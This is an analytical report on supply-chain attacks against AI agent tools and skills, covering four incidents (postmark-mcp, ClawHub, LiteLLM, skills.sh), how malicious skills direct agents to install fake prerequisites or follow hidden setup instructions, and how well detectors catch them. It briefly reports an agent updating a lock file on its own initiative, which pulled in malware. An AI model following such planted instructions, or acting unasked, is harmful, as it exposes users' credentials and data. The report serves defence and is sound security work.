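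Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, installed 604 releases of 39 packages and requested the tool list from each. They found 2,004 changes to existing tools between consecutive releases, and 1,197 of these changes affected the input format. Nearly all came from popular third-party packages, which changed about eight tools per update on average. Users would quickly tire of approving each changed tool, at least with packages like these. A few packages account for much of the change, so Ameur and colleagues don't present their figures as a rate for all of MCP.

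Most of these changes look like ordinary development, but even a change made in good faith can let a tool do more than the user approved. In one release of Desktop Commander, the tool for running commands, `execute_command`, accepted a command and a time limit. In the next release, the model could also choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a programmer would call the update compatible. But a user who had set rules for commands in one shell now had a tool that could run them in another. Ameur and colleagues found at least 76 compatible changes that similarly added or widened an input affecting what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs.

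Changes can also make a model worse at its tasks even when no attacker is involved. When Liu and colleagues simulated updates modelled on the real ones, the task scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by about 14%.

Comparing definitions still misses changes in what the code does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from the database server DBHub. In version 0.22.2, one call could alter the database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call. The tool's definition did not show the difference. The newer version was safer, so a user who had refused all updates would have kept the flaw.

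Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, looked for such changes by calling tools with test inputs and comparing the answers. They ran the tests eleven times over eleven weeks on 59 tools from 16 servers. Seven tools gave different responses although their installed versions were fixed, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. These differences could have innocent causes, such as an update to another package that the server loads or a change in the online service behind it. A sample of 59 tools is also too small to establish a general rate.

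Remote servers remain the largest gap in the evidence. According to Afsar, 49.7% of servers in the registry were available only remotely on 22 August 2026, up from 42.6% on 14 July. Padilla requested live tool lists twice, but usually only 30 seconds apart, and doesn't report separately how many had changed. Liu and colleagues followed remote servers on the hosting platform Smithery for three months. They break down the changes in tool definitions by kind but don't say how often tools changed. They also report that the share of servers available fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

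Test calls like those Chen and colleagues used could in principle also reveal changes in remote code, but only if the changes affect the response. They would probably miss hidden copying like that in the Postmark case.

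## What happened in the known attacks, and when were they noticed?

Four attacks on third-party tools between September 2025 and August 2026 have dated first-hand reports, so we can work out how long each one lasted. The *detection delay* is the time from the first harmful release to the first public warning. The *exposure window* is the time during which people can still install a harmful version or are still running one. It can be much longer than the detection delay, because a tool removed from a catalogue stays on the computers where it is already installed.

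### postmark-mcp, September 2025

The email service Postmark had written its own tool server and put the code on GitHub, but hadn't published it on npm. According to the news site The Hacker News, a developer with the username phanpak uploaded a package called `postmark-mcp` to npm on 15 September 2025. The security company Koi, which found the attack, reports that the developer had copied Postmark's code and that the first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, had one extra line that added a hidden recipient at the domain giftshop.club to every email. Koi found no other change in that version, so comparing its tool definitions with the previous version's would not have revealed the attack.

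Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed, and Koi's researchers then read the code. They published their findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the detection delay was eight days. Koi says its software detected the hidden recipient as soon as version 1.0.16 introduced it. If so, most of the eight days passed after the first alarm. But Koi sells this software and doesn't give the date of the alarm.

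The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installs, but copies already installed kept sending emails to the hidden recipient. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email. Nobody has published how many users did so, so it isn't known whether or when the exposure ended.

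Accounts of the case disagree on several points, and the dates settle most of them. The harmful version was eight days old when Koi published its report warning of assistants that copy emails to a stranger "for months". In *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), a security advisory from 26 September, Snyk likewise tells people to assume exposure if they had used the package since mid-September. The dates also weaken the popular story that the developer patiently built up trust. If The Hacker News has the upload date right, all fifteen harmless versions came out within about two days, so people probably trusted the package more because of Postmark's name.

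The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, while Koi reports 1,500 a week. Both can be right, because the package was on npm for only about ten days, so one week's downloads would be most of the total. Infosecurity Magazine's figure of 15,000 users is probably a mistake, because the article says that the 20% who were active made up about 300 organisations, but 20% of 15,000 is 3,000.

The number of stolen emails is an estimate by Koi, which calls it a guess. Koi assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads, or 300, were in active use, that each active user was an organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. This gives 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Downloads usually overstate the number of users, so the true figure could be far lower.

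### The ClawHub campaign, January and February 2026

Most attackers on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, published skills that were harmful from the first version. To publish a skill, they needed only a GitHub account at least one week old, according to The Hacker News (2026). The earliest harmful skill in *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, a Chinese security company's response team, is a supposed trading bot from 27 January. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes 28 harmful skills from 27 to 29 January and a second group of 386 from 31 January to 2 February.

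Nearly all the skills worked the same way. Their instructions had a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install a helper program first. On a Mac, the install command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, the download was a password-protected archive, which kept virus scanners from looking inside. A few skills used other methods. One trading skill had a working search function with a line of code in the middle that gave the attacker control of the machine.

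Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) reports that 341 were malicious, 335 of them from one campaign. Antiy CERT dates Koi's report to 1 February, five days after the first known harmful skill and one day after the main wave began. The harmful skills were not hard to find once someone looked. OpenSourceMalware's team found its first one within a few minutes, and many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of the instructions.

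Removal took longer. OpenSourceMalware contacted the maintainers several times and found that most of the skills were still in the marketplace's GitHub repository. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a feature that hides a skill once more than three users have reported it. On 3 February, the project announced that it had removed the known skills by hand. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one skill that disappeared that day while a variant with almost the same name stayed online and had nearly 100 installs. On 5 February, Antiy CERT could still access 60 harmful packages from a single account.

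ClawHub later added automatic scanning, but a few harmful skills stayed available. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that users could still download one skill in mid-May although another firm had exposed it in March. Deleting a skill didn't always end the attacker's access, because some skills that posed as automatic updaters had set up a scheduled job on the user's machine that kept the connection open.

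Reports of the campaign give very different totals:

| Date (2026) | Who counted | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | All 2,857 skills listed at the time |
| 3 February | OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Uploads by seven accounts |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | 1,184 | Packages in the marketplace's whole history, including removed ones |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | A scan of more than 10,700 skills |

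The counts differ partly because ClawHub nearly quadrupled in about two weeks, so Koi found more malicious skills even though their share fell from 11.9% to 7.7%. Antiy CERT's count is higher than the one Koi published eleven days later, which growth can't explain. The likely reason is that Antiy CERT included packages that the marketplace had already removed. Its count therefore better estimates how many harmful skills had ever been uploaded, while Koi's audits are closer to the chance of picking a harmful skill on a given day. Snyk (2026) reports a higher number still, 1,467, but it counts "malicious payloads" from a broader study of agent skills.

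None of these totals is a count of separate attacks. VirusTotal (2026) found 314 malicious skills from one account, hightower6eu, on 2 February, and Antiy CERT attributed 677 to it three days later. OpenSourceMalware lists 28 copies of this account's auto-updater skill, each with a different random ending on its name. Two accounts uploaded 90% of the 1,184 packages Antiy CERT counted. The campaign therefore looks like a few people uploading many skills, and anyone who recognised one of them could quickly find hundreds more.

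The number of victims is unknown. The skills from hightower6eu had almost 7,000 downloads when OpenSourceMalware counted them, or about 20 per skill. Antiy CERT reported 14,285 downloads for the 60 packages that were still online. A download did no damage until the user or the agent followed the instructions and installed the helper program.

### The LiteLLM compromise, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use language models from many providers. Some tool servers depend on it, though it isn't itself a tool for agents. On 24 March 2026, attackers published harmful versions of it on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token that leaked through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. By 24 March, the campaign had also reached npm and several other targets, according to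 Datadog Security Labs, so the short detection delay for LiteLLM applies only to that package.

Callum McMahon, an engineer at the company FutureSearch, published the first warning. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* includes a log of his investigation, and together with PyPI's figures and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* it gives this timeline (all times are UTC):

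- 10:52: The attackers upload version 1.82.8.
- 10:58: On McMahon's laptop, Cursor starts an old tool server. The launcher, uvx, downloads the newest LiteLLM with it.
- 11:09: McMahon forces the frozen laptop to restart.
- 11:40: He finds the malware with the help of Claude Code.
- 11:58: He confirms that the harmful version is still on PyPI and writes to PyPI's security team.
- 12:02: He publishes a warning on FutureSearch's website.
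- Between 13:00 and 13:30: PyPI puts LiteLLM in quarantine, which blocks further installs.
- 15:27: PyPI lifts the quarantine after the deletion of the harmful versions.

The warning came 70 minutes after the upload, largely because the attackers had made a mistake. Their malware ran whenever Python started, and its first step was to start Python again, so each new process started another until the laptop had about 11,000. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who pointed out that the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this error.

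McMahon's AI assistant, Claude Code, first concluded that the processes were not malware and attributed them to a runaway session of its own. It identified the real cause only after McMahon rejected this explanation and asked it to keep looking.

PyPI gives slightly different figures of 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to first report and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. McMahon's email came only 66 minutes after the upload of version 1.82.8, so PyPI may have started counting from the other harmful version, 1.82.7, which the attackers presumably uploaded a little earlier.

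PyPI reports that people and automated systems downloaded the harmful versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine. FutureSearch reports 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, which seems to cover only part of that period. PyPI's figure is the better one because PyPI runs the catalogue, but both figures measure downloads, not the number of people affected.

The LiteLLM warning was not unusually fast for PyPI. Three days later, the same campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services, and PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 45 minutes. PyPI's trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload.

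The quarantine didn't remove the malware from machines that already had it. McMahon deleted it from his laptop, but it ran again when he reopened Cursor, because the editor automatically started the same tool server. Thieves can also use stolen credentials after the package is gone. A security advisory on Openwall (2026) told everyone who had installed and run LiteLLM to assume its credentials were exposed and to replace them.

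GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, helped investigate a case in which an AI agent brought in the malware. The agent was working on an experimental machine-learning project with LiteLLM in its *lock file*, which lists the exact version of every package a program uses. The agent decided to update this file, and the update downloaded and ran the harmful version. Ordinary update programs did much the same with the npm package axios a week later. The agent's project was outside the company's security monitoring, and the infection was discovered only because the load on the system was unusual.

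GitGuardian doesn't say how long this took. The attackers' bug probably caused the unusual load too, in which case a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed on both machines. The agent also played a small part. It wasn't tricked by a hidden instruction, and it ran an update as many programmers routinely do, but no person had decided to update that day.

### The skills.sh campaign, July 2026

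The skills.sh case is the clearest rug pull of the four, because the skills gained users while they were harmless. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it from repository records and archived pages. On 2 July 2026, the GitHub user karli-paperclip registered a web domain that resembled the name of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The user also copied Paperclip's whole source code, including its skills, into a lookalike account. By 5 July, the copied skills were listed on skills.sh, a public directory run by the cloud company Vercel, and were still identical to the originals.

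On 6 July the attacker added harmful code to the program around the skills, and on 11 July to the skills themselves. The skills' main files still described ordinary tasks. The harmful command was in a separate setup guide, which an agent would open only if it needed to install Paperclip. The attacker presented the guide's method as the only supported way to install it. An agent that followed the guide downloaded a program from the attacker's server, ran it and deleted it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program searched 127 places for passwords, keys and other credentials.

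Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August, after its researchers ran a large batch of skills in a test environment while preparing a conference talk. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. By then the skills had been harmful for about 22 days and had spent much of July on the directory's list of trending skills. The public report came after the removal, so the detection delay was at least 22 days. Copies may remain on users' machines and in other catalogues.

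The counters on skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. TechRadar reported this figure under the headline *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, but Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people were affected. The counters include repeat installs by the same user, and the total combines the counts for several skills from one repository.

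The archived figures suggest that this inflates the total about sixfold. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs on the trending list and six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. The simplest explanation is that most users installed the whole set at once and were each counted six times. In that case, 1.7 million would correspond to roughly 280,000 installs of the set, including repeats. Scripts may account for many of those. One skill already had 2,264 installs on 5 July, when the copied repository was three days old, a surprisingly high number for an unknown publisher.

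Even a real install did not necessarily do harm. Anyone who installed a skill before 11 July had a clean copy unless they later updated it, and an agent that never needed to install Paperclip had no reason to open the setup guide.

The same attacker had much less success on PyPI. On 13 July, the attacker published a package there with similar malware, which sent stolen data to the same web address as the skills. Amazon's package scanner and a researcher named Kamil Mańkowski reported it within two hours. Mańkowski reported a second package on 20 July, less than an hour after it appeared. Despite these early reports, both packages still recorded downloads until 26 July.

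This comparison shows the effect of the catalogue more clearly than any comparison between the four cases, because the attacker and the stolen data were the same. PyPI works with outside researchers who regularly scan its packages and can report malware directly. The difference may also come from the form of the attack, since scanning for harmful code is much more established than scanning for harmful instructions. But the skills' setup guide contained the same domain as the PyPI malware, so someone who searched skills.sh for it on 13 July could have found the skills 19 days before Zenity Labs did.

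### The intervals compared

| Case | First harmful release | First sign | Public warning | Detection delay | Removal | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | 17 September 2025 | Alarm in Koi's software, date unknown | 25 September | 8 days | By the publisher, after Koi contacted him | Installed copies that still forwarded emails |
| ClawHub | 27 January 2026; main wave from 31 January | Koi's audit, shortly before the warning | 1 February | 5 days; 1 day for the main wave | From 3 February, incomplete | Malware and scheduled jobs on users' machines |
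| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026, 10:52 | A frozen laptop, before 11:09 | 12:02 the same day | 70 minutes | Quarantine after 2 hours 32 minutes | Stored copies and stolen credentials |
| skills.sh | 11 July 2026 | Zenity Labs' tests, 1 August | August, after the removal | At least 22 days | 2 August | Copies on users' machines and in other catalogues |

LiteLLM is the only case with a published warning from an affected user. Researchers whose job is to examine tools found the other three, and the Zenity Labs team was looking for examples for a talk. For eight days, users of `postmark-mcp` could have found the hidden recipient in their email logs, but there is no report that anyone did.

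### What the known cases leave out

The four detection delays range from 70 minutes to more than three weeks, but their average would be a poor estimate of the delay for attacks in general. An attack gets a detailed report only if somebody finds it and considers it worth writing about, so many attacks that ended quickly are left out, as are all those that nobody has found.

Quick catches rarely get much attention. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of harmful and vulnerable packages, describes an npm package that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. On installation, it sent information about the user's computer to an outsider. Amazon's scanner found it, and the result was a short technical entry. If a catalogue rejects a harmful tool before listing it, there may be no public record at all. The attacker's two PyPI packages would probably have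 been equally obscure if Zenity Labs hadn't connected them to the skills. Because quick catches are underreported, the published cases make detection look slower than it is.

Undiscovered attacks have the opposite effect, because an attack that began in spring and is still running has no detection delay yet and can't appear in the table. New marketplaces make this worse because they haven't existed long enough for long delays to occur. ClawHub, for example, was only weeks old when Koi audited it.

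Suppose attackers release 100 harmful tools. Automated checks catch 70 within hours, and one of these gets a detailed report because the package is famous. Researchers find another 20 after about three weeks and write about ten of them. Nobody finds the last 10. A reader of the eleven reports would see a typical delay of about three weeks, although most of the attacks ended within hours. The reader might also conclude that every attack ends within about three weeks, although 10 are still running. The real proportions are unknown, so nobody can correct the published delays for both errors.

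The kind of harm also affects which attacks become known. Malware that freezes a laptop or contacts a server already known to researchers is relatively easy to notice. In a deliberate search of the ClawHub marketplace, Unit 42 found a skill that gave financial advice and steered users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The skill fetched its list of products from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time. A user would see a normal answer with a working link and have little reason to complain.

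In all four cases, outsiders could download the harmful files and examine them. None involved a remote tool server whose publisher secretly changed its code, although customers are least able to see that kind of change. Attackers may not have needed this method while open marketplaces were so easy to use, but if someone had used it carefully, the attack would probably have gone unreported.

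## Why do checks before use miss harmful tools?

The line of code that made `postmark-mcp` harmful added a hidden recipient to every email. A legitimate mail tool might contain almost the same line, because some firms archive their mail by copying each outgoing message to an address of their own. A reviewer who reads the code can see that the tool copies emails and where it sends the copies, but not whether the customer wanted the copies made or who reads them.

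*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between capability, which is what code makes possible, and intent, which is the purpose it serves. The paper's example is a standard JavaScript function for running other programs, which appears both in ordinary build scripts and in malware that gives an attacker control of the machine. Anyone who vets a tool therefore has to infer the publisher's purpose from code that an honest publisher could also have written.

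One way to narrow the gap is to compare what a tool does with what it is supposed to do. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for skills built on this idea. The detector collects the security-sensitive operations in a skill's files. A small language model then reads the main file, lists the capabilities the stated task should need, and checks whether the operations fit them. Running commands fits a skill that deploys software but looks odd in one that processes documents. This comparison could catch a calculator that reads private keys. It helps much less with a mail tool that has a hidden recipient, because a mail tool is supposed to send email.

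### Eleven detectors on the same packages

Guo and colleagues tested 11 detectors on npm packages, the format in which many local tool servers are distributed. The test set contained 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular packages that they presumed harmless. Before the test, three specialists reviewed the malicious set and removed 1,367 versions that appeared on public lists but did nothing recognisably malicious.

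*Recall*, the share of malicious packages that a detector flags, ranged from 44% to 99%. *Precision*, the share of flagged packages that are malicious, ranged from 50% to almost 100%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

| Detector | How it decides | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (without running the code) | Flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% | 66.7% |
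| GENIE | Looks for strict patterns, such as three kinds of system data going to one web address | 46.1% | 99.8% | 63.1% |
| SAP (decision tree) | Compares statistics of the files with those of known malware | 65.6% | 99.9% | 79.2% |
| GuardDog | Follows data from sensitive sources to the network and exempts known harmless install scripts | 89.9% | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| SocketAI | Asks a language model to judge the code by itself | 44.4% | 98.2% | 61.2% |
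| IntelGuard | Asks the same model to compare the code with known malware | 93.8% | 98.2% | 96.0% |

The first two rows show the two ways of handling the gap. Packj flags packages for being capable of harm, so it catches nearly all the malware but also flags more than 6,200 of the 7,288 harmless packages. GENIE flags a package only when there is strong evidence of malicious intent. The packages it flags are almost always malware, but it misses malware that steals only one or two kinds of system data.

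The difference between SocketAI and IntelGuard is more surprising, because both ran on GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI has the model challenge its first findings, and the model often rejected correct ones. IntelGuard gives the model similar cases from a collection based on more than 8,000 reports of earlier attacks. Knowledge of past malware apparently helped far more than extra reasoning. The team rebuilt SocketAI from a published description, so the commercial product may do better. IntelGuard's score may also be too high, because its collection and the test set both draw on publicly reported malware, and a new kind of attack would have no similar case to retrieve.

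Detectors also become less effective as malware changes. SAP's decision tree caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% of the malware from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that malware had become simpler over that period, rather than better hidden. The average package made 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023, and some later packages did little more than run one command that downloaded the rest of the attack. SAP had learned to recognise bulky, scrambled code, so it often missed new malware that looked like an ordinary small package.

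In 21% of the malicious versions, the whole attack was an install command in the package's settings file, where legitimate packages also keep their install commands. The JavaScript files contained nothing harmful, so a detector that scans only the program code would miss the attack.

### Would scanning every release help?

Guo and colleagues looked for eight evasion techniques, such as scrambling the code or checking for a test environment, and found that 80.3% of the malicious versions used none of them. Their explanation is that npm does not scan packages before publication, so attackers have little reason to disguise their code.

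Much malware is simple, and a registry could stop it by scanning every release before publishing it. GuardDog needs about 2.6 seconds per package and caught nine out of ten malicious versions in the test. Malware like this gets through mainly because outside scanners start only after the package is available. In the July campaign on skills.sh, the attacker's PyPI packages were reported within two hours, but people could install them in the meantime.

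However, the 80.3% probably overstates how simple malware is, because the test set contains only packages that somebody caught, and simple malware is easier to catch. Attackers would also adapt if scanning became mandatory. GuardDog is public, so an attacker could run it and rewrite a package until it passed.

It's hard to say how much this rewriting would achieve. The average detector caught only 53% of packages built to resist analysis. But IntelGuard caught at least two thirds of the packages using any one technique. Packages that combined four or more techniques also set off more detectors than those with two or three, because heavy disguise is conspicuous. Mandatory scanning would probably stop the careless majority of attackers and make the rest work harder, which seems well worth a few seconds per release.

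Catalogues of tool servers could check their listings more than they do. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the company OX Security found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 indexed MCP servers. Some listings pointed to expired domains, and others to consumer tunnels, which are services that make a program on a private computer reachable from the web. A catalogue could find expired domains automatically, without judging anyone's intent.

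### Three scanners, three different answers

ClawHub checks skills before listing them. According to Koc and colleagues, in May 2026 three scanners examined each skill, and a review program called ClawScan combined their results with the skill's origin and moderation history. ClawScan then rated the skill clean, suspicious or malicious and wrote a summary card for it. The designers have also proposed that the registry sign approved skills, but it doesn't do this yet.

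The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of the 67,453 skills in the snapshot, 35,600 were flagged by at least one scanner, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. Just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the snapshot, were flagged by all three.

| Scanner | What it inspects | Skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses, with about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 | 12.7% | 72.8% |
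| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords or dangerous commands | 4,434 | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities | 32,856 | 75.3% | 6.8% |

The disagreement is a little less strange than the 81.9% makes it look. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the catalogue and accounts for 91% of the skills with a single flag. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged, the two would have agreed on only 16% of their combined flags. VirusTotal and the static analysis make a fairer comparison, because they flagged similar numbers of skills and both look for harmful content in the files. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586. If they had flagged skills at random, they would have shared about 340.

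Scanners that inspect different things can be expected to disagree somewhat. An antivirus engine may recognise a password stealer among a skill's files but miss a paragraph telling the agent to send a customer list to a stranger, while SkillSpector reads that paragraph but can't recognise the password stealer. A skill that only one scanner flags may be a real danger that the others can't detect or a false alarm, and the number of flags doesn't show which.

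A scanner's flag reveals little about a developer's intent, as examples from Koc and colleagues show. A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's highest risk score, 100, because it uses the user's login. ClawScan rated the same skill clean because its description openly covers what it does. A remote control for Roku devices came from a known OpenClaw maintainer and worked as intended, but ClawScan rated it suspicious because it also accepted commands through channels that its description barely mentioned. ClawScan rated a browser skill malicious because it openly advertised ways around bot detection. That skill did what its users wanted, and the likely victims were the websites they visited.

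These verdicts can't show which scanner is right, because nearly all of them came from a language model that had been given the scanners' results. SkillSpector also relies partly on a language model, so its agreement with ClawScan on suspicious skills may reflect a shared way of judging. No scanner flagged 50 of the 206 skills rated malicious; ClawScan judged those by their origin and moderation history. The team comes from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Both organizations have an interest in the conclusion that a registry needs several layers of scanning. Still, the lack of overlap doesn't depend on whether the verdicts are correct.

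### What tests on malicious skills measure

A better test would use skills that people have confirmed as malicious. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the npm study, contains 703 such skills that attackers had published, each reviewed by two researchers. The collection has little variety, since 81% of the skills came from two accounts. In 86.3%, the skill named a fake prerequisite for the agent to install, the trick used throughout the ClawHub campaign.

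Testing a detector only on these skills mostly tests it against one campaign. To cover other attacks, the team used a language model without the usual training to refuse such requests to write more malicious skills. An agent then ran each skill in a sealed test environment, and 3,214 passed a check that they contained the intended attack. VirusTotal's recall differed by 66 percentage points depending on the part of the benchmark. It ranked first among the detectors on the real skills alone but near the bottom on a broader set.

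The best detector designed for skills caught 98.4% of the attacks that used harmful code, but did far worse on hidden instructions and on attempts to take control of the agent. Older tools did not solve these problems. Package scanners examine only the code, and defences against prompt injection examine only the text, but an attack can depend on how the two work together. For instance, the instructions may tell the agent to download a settings file, which a harmless-looking script then loads. Some older tools caught most attacks but were useless in practice, including one that flagged 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills.

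Neither part of the benchmark gives a realistic score. The real skills reflect what two busy accounts did in early 2026, while the generated ones include attacks that criminals may never try. A generated skill also passed the check if the agent noticed the hidden instructions and refused them, so some of the attacks that detectors missed might have failed against a careful model.

Ou and colleagues tested their own detector, which had an F1 score of 0.905 on *MalSkillBench* and 0.807 on a separate collection of 157 malicious skills from public registries. The drop is some reason to expect lower scores outside the larger benchmark. However, the second collection has its own bias, since 86 of its skills came from a single upload that imitated well-known brands.

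### Running the tool before approving it

A reviewer can also run a tool and observe what reading it can't show, such as which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) argues that skills need such a test because their harm may be spread across instructions, scripts and settings. It reports that simpler checks missed up to 89% of the malicious skills whose harm came from instructions or from several parts working together.

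In their own system, a language model first reads the whole skill, and a second stage runs suspicious skills in a sealed environment and records every action. But a skill reaches the second stage only if the model and an outside scanner have both flagged it. The test run can confirm a suspicion or clear a harmless skill, but it can't find a harmful skill that seemed harmless when read, which is the case where recording its actions would help most.

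The test result also depends on what the reviewers ask the agent to do. In one example, after researchers sent hostile prompts, the agent used a skill for a Chinese social network to schedule ten background jobs within 29 seconds, each set to repeat every minute. This is good evidence that the skill was vulnerable, but weaker evidence that its author meant harm. Tests can easily miss harmful skills too. The sealed environment used for *MalSkillBench* stopped each run after six minutes, so a skill that waited an hour before acting would have appeared harmless. The first fifteen versions of `postmark-mcp` were harmless, so they would have passed a test of any length.

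Koc and colleagues consider test runs the most accurate evidence, but difficult to provide for a whole registry. At six minutes per skill, one machine would need about 281 days to test all 67,453 skills on ClawHub. A hundred machines would need about three days, so the machine time is manageable. It is harder to write realistic tasks for each skill and find people to interpret the results.

### Why most alarms are false

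People have to interpret the results because nearly everything in a registry is harmless. According to Ou and colleagues, the collection of 157 malicious skills came from 98,380 skills, or about one in 627, and the malicious ones were confirmed by their behaviour.

Suppose a detector flags 95% of malicious skills and only 3% of harmless ones. In that collection, it would flag about 149 of the 157 malicious skills and about 2,947 of the 98,223 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its alarms would be right. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 516 hours, or about 13 working weeks.

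In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the detector's recall and *f* the share of harmless skills it flags, then the share of alarms that are right is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the same detector, the answer depends heavily on *p*:

| Estimate of how many skills are malicious | Malicious skills | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Skills confirmed by their behaviour | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) | 5% |
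| ClawScan's automated verdicts, May 2026 | 206 of 67,453 (0.31%) | 9% |
| Snyk's confirmed payloads, counted as one per skill | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) | 38% |
| Koi's audit during the ClawHub campaign | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) | 81% |

If about 3% of skills were malicious, half of the detector's alarms would be right. The share was higher in ClawHub's worst week, so an alarm then was quite trustworthy, but the same detector's alarms would usually be wrong in a quiet month. The 157 confirmed malicious skills are best treated as a minimum, because some others may not have misbehaved while researchers were watching.

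Some published figures are much higher, but they include honest mistakes, such as a password left in a file. Snyk found a critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills it studied and some flaw in 36.8%, or 1,467 skills. Elsewhere, Snyk calls these 1,467 "malicious payloads", a label that seems to cover careless authors as well as attackers. A scanner that looks for flaws has an easier task, because flaws are common. This is one reason 56% of the findings that Kraishan checked by hand could be right.

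The problem doesn't show in published scores because test sets contain so much malware. Nearly half of the packages in the npm test were malicious. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 of the 7,288 harmless ones, or 1.5%, and 98% of the packages it flagged were malicious. At the same error rates on the 98,380 skills, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. This comparison is rough because IntelGuard is designed for packages, and popular packages cause more false alarms than typical ones. Still, no plausible correction would bring the figure near 98%.

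Requiring two detectors to agree helps less than one might expect, because their mistakes overlap. In the npm test, GuardDog flagged about 179 harmless packages and IntelGuard 108. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have shared about three. The real number was about 29, calculated from the precision and recall that Guo and colleagues report for the pair. Presumably some harmless packages behave so unusually that they look suspicious to any detector. At the pair's error rates, about a quarter of the alarms on the 98,380 skills would be right, and 21 or 22 of the 157 malicious skills would get through.

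False alarms lead to missed attacks because a registry has to respond to every flag. In the first example, if it blocks every flagged skill, it turns away about 20 harmless ones for each malicious one, and publishers will complain. If it shows a warning instead, users learn that the warning is usually wrong. ClawHub rates 38% of its skills suspicious, and few people will investigate more than a third of a catalogue. The remaining choice is to make the detector less sensitive, which lets more harmful tools through. SAP's decision tree flagged only about five harmless packages in the npm test, but it missed a third of the malware.

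### Tools that are harmful from the start

Even a perfect detector could approve a tool that becomes harmful later. How often this happens affects where to spend effort. *Plug and Pray*, a study by OX Security, which sells security software, covered 542,207 software components from July to October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports, in a passage about MCP servers, that 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed. The magazine doesn't say how many servers this covers, but the figure can only refer to those OX had flagged, because otherwise most MCP servers would be malicious.

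If the figure is roughly right, it is evidence against the view that most harmful tools start out clean and change after approval. The ClawHub campaign is also evidence against that view. A check before listing is not too early to catch a tool that is harmful from the start, so such tools get through because the check fails for the other reasons or because nobody does it. Better vetting could then prevent more attacks than the attention paid to rug pulls suggests.

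However, the 82% probably overestimates how many tools were never clean. A server that turned harmful in May would already have been malicious when OX first saw it in July. Later changes may also be harder to detect, so fewer of them would appear among the flagged servers. The figure also counts servers, while the harm depends on how many people use them. The skills.sh family in TechRadar's report turned harmful only later, yet it probably reached far more users than most skills that are harmful from the start.

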